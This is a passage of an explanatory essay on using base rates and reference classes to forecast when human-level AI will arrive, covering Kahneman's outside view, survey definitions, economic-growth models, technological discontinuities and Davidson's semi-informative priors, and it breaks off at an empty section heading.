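# Base rates of AI progress and what they say about when human-level AI will arrive

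## How a base rate becomes a forecast of human-level AI

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. For example, a doctor might tell a patient what share of people with the same diagnosis live another five years. Forecasters can use base rates for human-level AI too, although on most definitions nobody has yet built it. They take a rate from the past, such as how often ambitious technologies succeed or how fast test scores rise, and calculate when AI would match people at that rate. The calculation is usually short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs.

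### The inside view and the outside view

The method grew out of the psychology of planning. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, or base-rate data, describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and they neglect distributional information even when they have plenty. One result is what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take even though they know that their earlier projects overran. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error often appears even when planners are penalized for it.

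Part of the cause is that small risks add up. A building goes up on time only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps could each delay the work, and each has a 7% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%. A planner who considers the mishaps one at a time will correctly judge each of them unlikely, but will still be late more often than not.

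The best-known example is Kahneman's account, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, of a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, all between one and a half and two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he ranked the present team slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier, Fox had also guessed about two years. The book took eight years, and the schools never used it.

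Kahneman and Tversky later called the team's first forecast the inside view, because it came from the details of the project, and the second the outside view, because it came from a class of similar projects. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) traces over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies. People have since applied the term "outside view" much more widely. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys and the mere feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction among its uses.

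A base rate need not be the whole forecast. Kahneman and Tversky proposed to start from the average of the class and move towards the expert's own guess only as far as the expert's skill warrants:

forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such guesses and the outcomes, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect prediction). Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that this rule will almost never predict a runaway success, but they argue that a fallible editor can catch a few of the real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. They also admit that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

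It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. Kahneman and Tversky thought that many forecasting problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, were essentially unique, with few or no similar cases to consult. Predicting the date of human-level AI looks like the same sort of problem. They suggested changing the quantity being forecast to one that can be compared across cases. For example, the costs of two new products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets are fairly comparable. Similarly, AI forecasters have no sample of past arrivals of human-level AI, so they use samples of other ambitious technologies, of research fields, or of yearly gains on tests.

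People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have no way to make up for their lack of practice. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside those ranges more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did far better, probably because they make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learn the result, which nobody forecasting human-level AI can do.

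### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI loosely means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Most forecasts use a more exact definition, and differences between these definitions can change the forecast date by decades.

The longest-running series of expert surveys asks about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined it as the point where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They adapted the term from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which set a much lower bar of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Every task" includes physical work, so a machine that could do every office job but could not wire a house would not count as HLMI.

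The same surveys also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 round the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap remains in the newest round, with dates of 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on answers collected in December 2024.

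Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, and some of it may be an effect of wording. Wording affected answers elsewhere in the 2023 survey, where two groups answered logically equivalent questions about when HLMI would arrive. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away.

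In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a model that treats AI research as a series of failed attempts. He defines AGI as a computer program, or a set of programs, that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. The definition excludes physical work. Each program in a set can be narrow, as long as together they meet this standard.

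A third approach picks out one occupation. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence will be reached. One is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The counterpart for research is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would keep in preference to all its human researchers. Such a system might be useless at surgery or law, but it matters to forecasters because it would work on improving AI itself.

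People do not even agree on the order in which these lines will be crossed. The machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in roughly 30 to 45 years, depending on where the respondents had studied, and AI researchers in 80 to 125 years. They placed AI research among the last jobs to be automated, whereas the AI Futures Project treats its automation as an intermediate stage.

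### The five parts of the forecast

Whatever the finish line, a base-rate forecast needs five things, and Fox's answer about the textbook already contained them all.

| Part | In the textbook forecast | In a forecast of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class (the past cases) | Teams that set out to write a curriculum from scratch | Ambitious technologies, fields of AI research, or earlier years of AI progress |
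| Rate | About 60% finish, in seven to ten years | A chance of success per year, or an amount of progress per year |
| Clock (what the rate runs on) | Calendar years | Calendar years, or resources such as researchers' time and computing power |
| Distance left | From a few chapters to a complete draft | From today's systems to the chosen definition |
| Assumption that the rate holds | This team will meet the usual troubles | Future progress will run at the past rate |

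The clock is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a field covered a fifth of the distance to human level in 20 years, with 1,000 researcher-years of work, and has since grown to 500 researchers. On a calendar clock, the remaining four fifths will take 80 years. On a clock that counts researcher-years, 4,000 remain, which 500 researchers will complete in eight years. The forecasts differ only in whether progress is assumed to depend on the passage of time or on the amount of research done.

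### Two ways to do the sum

The simpler form divides the remaining distance by the rate of progress. If a field has gone 30% of the way to human level in 15 years, its rate is two percentage points a year, 70 points remain, and the forecast is 70 ÷ 2 = 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson's survey of how far researchers think their fields have come provides data for this kind of calculation. The forecast depends heavily on whether the rate stays constant. If it doubled after ten years, the field would cover 20 points in the first decade and the other 50 at four points a year, reaching human level in 22.5 years instead of 35.

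The other form makes no claim about how near the goal is. It treats each year as a trial with some chance *p* of success, so that the chance of success within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The forecaster estimates *p* from the record of the reference class. For example, if 50 ambitious research projects together ran for 1,000 project-years and produced 20 successes, *p* is 2% a year. If AI belongs in this class, it has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten years, and its cumulative chance passes 50% in the 35th year.

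Both invented examples give a figure of 35 years, but it means something different in each. In the first, it is the predicted arrival time, so success in year ten would show that the forecaster had the distance or the rate badly wrong. In the second, it is the midpoint of a very wide spread. Success in year ten would be no great surprise, and there would still be a 13% chance of no success after a century. Oddly, a constant *p* also means that the forecaster learns nothing from waiting, so after 20 years without success the midpoint is still 35 years away. Davidson's model has this second form but lowers the chance as failures accumulate. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, his central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 if none has already arrived.

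### Compute as a clock

Forecasters who measure progress by resources used rather than years passed mostly count computation. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. *Effective compute* combines both in one number, training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a company trains this year's model with four times as many operations as last year's, and its new methods need only a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Because the two gains multiply, forecasters usually measure the growth still needed to reach human-level AI in powers of ten.

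Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model makes a forecast of this kind. According to Epoch AI's review of published forecasts, Cotra used the computation behind human intelligence to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then asked when someone could afford that much. The model's rate of progress combines better algorithms, cheaper hardware and a greater willingness to spend. Its estimates of the compute required vary widely, from about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, based on one human lifetime of brain activity, to about 10<sup>52</sup>, based on the whole of evolution. If effective compute grew tenfold every year (a round number for illustration), it would reach the higher estimate 28 years after the lower one.

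The forecasts in that review, most of them from 2022 or earlier, have median dates for transformative or general AI ranging from 2039 to after the year 3000. The range is so wide because small differences in the five parts compound. A forecaster who picks a near finish line and expects the rate to rise can predict a wait of about a year, while one who requires AI to do every task and assumes a slow, constant rate can predict a wait of centuries, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

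## Which past events AI should be compared with

Kahneman's textbook team could compare itself with other teams that had written curricula, but human-level AI has no such obvious set of past cases, so forecasters have to choose one. Their comparisons have mostly been with earlier bursts of optimism about AI, technologies such as electricity that spread over decades, accelerations of the world economy, and sudden jumps in single technologies. All of these comparisons are defensible, but the forecasts they support range from the 2040s to several centuries from now.

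### Earlier waves of AI optimism

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist compared the AI boom of the 2010s with those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In each earlier boom, people were impressed by demonstrations of things machines had never done before, but human-level AI did not follow. Hanson saw no sign that the 2010s boom, whose showpiece was the Go-playing program AlphaGo, was different. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He based that estimate on researchers' judgments of how far their fields had progressed, and he took the earlier booms as a reason not to shorten it.

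Three failed booms are weak evidence about the current one, though. If each boom had a 50% chance of success, three in a row would still fail one time in eight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued in 1998 that the early projects could not have succeeded because their computers were far too weak. If he was right, their failure is poor evidence about a boom with vastly more computing power. The current boom has also resembled the earlier ones less since 2019, because people now judge AI by daily use as well as by demonstrations.

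### Technologies that spread over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform the economy at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, the kind that nearly every industry can use. Each step of that process takes time, from inventing a method to building products on it to changing how firms and people work.

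The standard example is the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains in productivity came roughly forty years after electric power became available, once owners had redesigned whole factories around it and people had learned to run them. If software that could do all cognitive work existed in 2035 and followed the same schedule, its full economic effect would arrive around 2075.

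That rate comes from technologies, such as the dynamo, that could not help with their own adoption. An AI system that could do an engineer's or a manager's job could do some of the reorganizing needed to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would help less than it seems, because much of the delay comes from regulation, safety testing and organizational habits, and better software does not shorten those delays.

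### Accelerations of the world economy

Other forecasters ask whether AI could cause something like another industrial revolution. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, studied estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so economists can infer output from population. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the series well. He treated the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as a forerunner of these modes.

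| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold (over brain growth) |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold |

If the next mode brings a speed-up of similar size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated the timing from how much output grew during each mode. By that measure, the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996, so he thought it might well come within a century. In a December 2000 revision, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

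The caution was justified. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, with almost the same average error (1.8% instead of 1.7%). But it gives doubling times for the next mode from under three weeks to four years, and start dates from 1963 to 2162. His preferred model has also fitted recent decades poorly. It puts the economy midway between the farming and industrial modes in 2020, which implies that output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by then. According to the figures used in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

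David Roodman, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), modeled the same history as growth that has been accelerating all along, which *A note on historical economic growth* presents as the alternative to Hanson's modes. A larger economy can fund more innovation, which makes it grow faster still. When every doubling is shorter than the last, infinitely many of them can fit into a finite time. For example, if one doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10 and so on, output passes every limit within 80 years.

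Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and fitted the model to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE. Starting from 2019, the median simulated economy reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman does not treat 2047 as a literal deadline. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it looks.

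He also fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicted four times in a row. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar forecast that did much worse. They projected, partly as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

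Neither Hanson's model nor Roodman's includes AI, so to forecast AI from them, one has to assume that AI would cause the next acceleration.

### Opposite forecasts from the same economy

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) presents the 2047 explosion as an outside view and contrasts it with a reasonable inside view, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. But slow growth also has a base rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. A forecaster can therefore cite the past to defend either column below. Both columns start from world output of $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

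| Year | If output grows 2.5% a year | If the 12,000-year acceleration continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | $115 trillion | $500 trillion |
| 2046 | $143 trillion | $30,700 trillion |

By 2046 the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 200, only because they are based on different lengths of history. The record does not clearly favor either choice. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. Each doubling took on average about 45% less time than the one before. Someone who extrapolated that pattern in 1975 would have expected the next doubling in eight years and infinite output by about 1993. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. But someone in 1765 who expected the latest doubling time of 200 years to continue would have failed to predict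 the industrial revolution, since the next two doublings took 100 years and 40.

There is even a case for expecting growth to slow. In *Is Growth Additive*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) rises by a roughly constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity stands at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200.

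### Sudden jumps in a technology

All these growth models leave open whether AI itself might leap ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for such leaps in 38 technological trends and measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year, and an invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

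*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were "large", meaning at least a century's. Many of these came in trends so patchy that a jump was hard to distinguish from noise. Only 14 of the large ones were also "robust", meaning that the researchers judged them a clear break from the past trend. Ten events produced all 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

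On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, which makes the chance of a jump in the next 20 years about 2%. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, so if a measure of AI produced 50 new data points in those 20 years, the chance of at least one jump would be about 50%. The estimate here also depends on whether we count by years or by data points. Both rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On the other hand, AI might reach human level with a jump much smaller than a century of progress at its recent pace.

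The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Ratings of the best chess programs had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one either, although there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Grace cautions that two trends are a small sample.

She also describes how smooth progress can produce a jump. Early airplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. They kept getting faster, and when their range reached the required 1,600 miles or so in 1919, the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled. Something similar could happen in AI if a system's skills improved steadily but employers could use it unsupervised only above a certain level of reliability. The number of jobs it could do might then rise suddenly without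 a jump in any test score.

Hanson stresses in his interview that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon depends heavily on this "lumpiness". If it takes one great discovery, it could come in any year, including the next, but if it takes thousands of small advances, it almost certainly won't come very early. Hanson expects small advances because most innovation has happened that way.

### Whether these are reference classes at all

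Researchers have shown that reference classes improve some kinds of forecasts. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo objects that people claim the same support for quite different methods, which they also call "outside views". One of his examples is moving an estimate later to correct for other people's enthusiasm, and choosing by intuition how far to move it. He guesses that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. The term is so loose that Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. He would rather people said "reference class", "analogy", "trend extrapolation" or "intuition", since anyone who claims to have a reference class can expect to be asked why it is the right one.

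Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied with a stricter standard. He argued that in the experiments that support the outside view, people predicted a new case of the same kind as the old ones, such as how late they would finish their Christmas shopping, given how late they had been in earlier years. If a new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, he said, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. The curriculum teams that Fox remembered easily meet this standard. It can hardly be applied to Hanson's growth modes, because two or three transitions give very little idea of how much such transitions normally differ.

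Other commenters thought the line was less sharp. One pointed out that even the Christmas forecast requires a judgment about which years to include. Another cited the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose best performers, known as superforecasters, typically start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. They did well even though any political question has many possible reference classes and no clear rule for picking one. This is a fair reply to the claim that freedom to choose a reference class makes the method worthless. But Tetlock's forecasters mostly answered questions about the next year or so, which had much closer precedents than human-level AI does.

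The same commenter gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the power of the human brain. The commenter thought they should have been warier, because Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared much weaker machines with insects in the 1990s. Someone else replied that Bostrom had probably just meant "pretty dumb". If so, the example doesn't belong in the class, and because the class has few members, misreading even one can matter a lot.

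Later reviewers of Kokotajlo's post also disagreed about the remedy. One objected that people misuse many good concepts, and said that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. Another agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an "outside view" made the argument sound stronger than it was, but still found the term useful for describing reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms.

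### Rules for choosing a class

Critics call the resulting disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gathered many reference classes to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and thinks the criticism is informative but doesn't invalidate the approach. Some classes are still more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

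One way to narrow the choice is to look for past cases with the same cause. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why growth might have accelerated for millennia and then stopped accelerating around 1880. New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires an ever larger population to find them. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. More recently, richer societies have had fewer children, which broke the loop. Whether AI should be compared with the long period of acceleration or with the period since 1880 then depends on whether it would restore the loop, with extra output paying for more AI systems that do research instead of more children. Answering that takes a detailed view of what AI will be able to do, which is the inside view that the reference class was supposed to replace.

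The largest sample, AI Impacts' 88 discontinuities, comes from trends as remote from AI as the heights of pyramids and the sizes of warships. A long data series can also make a sample look bigger than it is. Hanson's series has 54 data points but only two changes of economic mode, and its early figures are mostly guesswork. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeler admits that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

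Ideally, forecasters would commit to a reference class before they knew what it implied. It is too late to do that with the famous classes, but there are partial substitutes. AI Impacts chose its trends in a biased way, but the direction of the bias is known, so its rates still serve as a rough upper limit. Old forecasts can also be tested on data that their makers had not seen. Von Foerster's population forecast failed that test, and simple extrapolation from 1975 would have failed it too.

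Averaging over many classes still requires choosing the weights and the type of average. Freitas-Groff estimated what share of species die out when a far more intelligent one appears. The figures ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%. Classes can also overlap. Hanson's modes, Roodman's model and the list of doubling times all summarize the history of one world economy, so treating them as independent would give that history too much weight. Averaging makes more sense for probabilities than for outcomes. Someone unsure whether to expect Roodman's explosion or 2.5% growth can give each a 50% chance, but neither class supports a growth rate halfway between.

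### When a capability exists and when it changes the economy

Some of these reference classes do not compete because they concern different events. The failed AI booms and the jumps in technology are evidence about when a capability will exist, while the growth models and the history of electricity are evidence about when a technology changes the economy. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2035 and, without contradiction, agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that its main economic effects will take decades longer.

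Defining advanced AI by economic growth can hide the difference between what AI can do and how much it changes the economy. According to Open Philanthropy, Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. A system that could do all cognitive work but that regulators kept out of most industries would not qualify. Yudkowsky has said that he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, economic data will not show beforehand that AI has become that capable.

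Economic forecasts are a poor guide to when AI will reach human level, because two economists could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still make very different predictions about its effects. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published predictions of AI's effect on growth. In the lowest, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, bringing it to 2.19%. At the other extreme, a scenario drawn from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has growth reaching 30% a year from 2028. Ten years at the lower rate would enlarge the economy by about 24%, while ten years at the higher rate would multiply it almost fourteenfold.

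The survey by Grace and colleagues defined both HLMI and the full automation of labor by what machines could do, not when employers would use them. The time technologies take to spread therefore should not explain why the surveyed researchers put full automation decades after HLMI.

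## Treating AI research as a run of failed attempts

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. A forecaster can treat each year since then as a failed attempt and use the run of failures to estimate the chance of success in the next year. The estimate depends mostly on how likely the forecaster assumes success was before anyone had tried.

### Laplace's rule of succession

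The obvious way to estimate a chance is to take the share of past attempts that succeeded. For AI that share is zero, which would make success impossible forever. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the mirror image of this problem. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on all *N* days so far. The share of successes is 100%, but three sunrises hardly justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, and updated on each sunrise. The chance that the sun rises tomorrow is then

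(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

After three sunrises, this gives 80%. The observer would get the same answer by starting with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, and then taking the share of successes.

In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson first applies this rule to AGI, software that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task. By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Adding the two imaginary observations makes 66, of which one is a success, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 also passed without AGI, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

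Davidson thinks this is much too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and the people at Dartmouth could have known this. A forecast that starts far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

The results of Laplace's rule also depend on the length of each trial. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. It rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

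People make a similar mistake when they guess that something will last about as long as it already has, which is roughly what the rule implies. Davidson's counterexample is a month-old building. Nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last far longer.

### Davidson's version

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort before any failures are seen. Call it *p*. Laplace's rule fixes *p* at 1/2. To get a lower value, the forecaster adds more imaginary failures. With *p* = 1/300, for example, there is one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After *m* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 / (1/*p* + *m*), and the chance of success within *n* further trials is

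*n* / (1/*p* − 1 + *m* + *n*)

The denominator is the sum of the imaginary failures, the real failures and the trials still to come. For *p* = 1/300, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4%. Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's 16/81 again.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will be 70 failures and ten years left before the end of 2036:

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
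|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Most of this drop comes from having fewer years left. With *p* = 1/300, the chance for a single year falls only from 1/364 in 2021 to 1/370 in 2027. Someone at the end of 2026 who looked 16 years ahead, to 2042, would still get a chance of about 4.2%.

The 64 real failures also have little effect on the estimate, because the 299 imaginary ones far outnumber them. In 1956, the chance of success within 16 years would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. More than six decades of failure lowered the 16-year chance by less than one percentage point. Davidson concludes that the lack of success so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. This method gives a very low chance only if one assumes from the start that AGI will probably take many centuries.

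The forecaster can also choose how fast to learn from failure by changing the number of imaginary successes. If *p* is 1/100 and there is one imaginary success, 100 failures lower the chance for the next trial to 1/200. With ten imaginary successes (and proportionally more imaginary failures), they lower it only to 1/110, and with a tenth of a success, they lower it to 1/1100. More imaginary observations represent more confidence about how hard the problem is. Davidson finds the extreme updates unreasonable and prefers using between half a success and one. At *p* = 1/300, using half a success instead of one lowers the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%, so this choice matters much less than *p* does.

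### Choosing the first-trial probability

With one imaginary success, *p* = 1/300 means a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort and a 50% chance within 299 years. Davidson bases the 1/300 figure on four reference classes.

He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years. That would correspond to a *p* of 1/76, but the list contains only successes, and AGI may be unusually ambitious. His cautious estimate is therefore 1/300 and his optimistic one 1/50. He also argues that nobody should give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims within a century, which rules out values of *p* below 1/3000.

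His next class guards against optimism. Researchers are trying to build many technologies that would change the world, and if each had a high chance of success, the method would predict too many successes. Davidson supposes that ten such technologies were being pursued in 2020 and that fewer than 0.5 of them should be expected to succeed in a decade, which gives him an upper limit of 1/100 for *p*. He doesn't state every step, but the numbers roughly work if each field, like AI, had already failed for 64 years. At *p* = 1/100, ten such fields would produce about 0.58 successes in ten years. If he expects only 0.25 successes, the limit falls to 1/300.

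Another upper limit comes from technologies that have transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two such transformations in history, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to how much technology advanced that year. AGI is only one possible cause of the next transformation, so its chance must be lower than the total chance of a transformation, which gives a limit of 1/130.

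AI Impacts looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures had stayed open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. Davidson trusts these data most but finds the comparison least relevant, since proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | How informative Davidson finds it |
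|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious field | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Above 0.5%; estimates of 4.2% and 12% | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Below 8.9% or 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

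Davidson settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The first-trial probability should reflect only what people could have known in 1956, but Davidson chose it knowing that 64 years of research had failed to produce AGI. If that knowledge lowered his estimate, those failures count against AGI twice, because the formula also adjusts for them.

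### When a trial is not a year

AI research is presumably more likely to succeed in a year when thousands of people work on it than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses a percentage because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, the field's rapid growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, and he doesn't think anyone knows enough to be that precise.

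To convert research effort into calendar years, he assumes that effort grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field and by 11% in AI. One year of AI research then contains as many trials as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 160, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of success by 2036 is 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Multiplying the trials by two and a half less than doubles the chance, because it also increases the number of past failures.

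Under his remaining definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train an AI system. This definition requires a way to convert between research and compute. Davidson uses OpenAI's finding that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to about 11 ordinary years of research. If spending on the largest training run reaches $100 million by 2036, the chance of AGI is about 7%, and if it reaches $100 billion, about 12%.

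He averages these results with others based on the computation done by brains or by evolution. In some of those, he counts failures only from the point when a training run could match two weeks of a human brain's computation, which excludes almost all past failures. Including them raises his central estimate on the compute clock to 15%.

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
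|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All of these figures are probabilities of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. The central and high figures for compute already include a 50% weight on a late start.

### When to start counting

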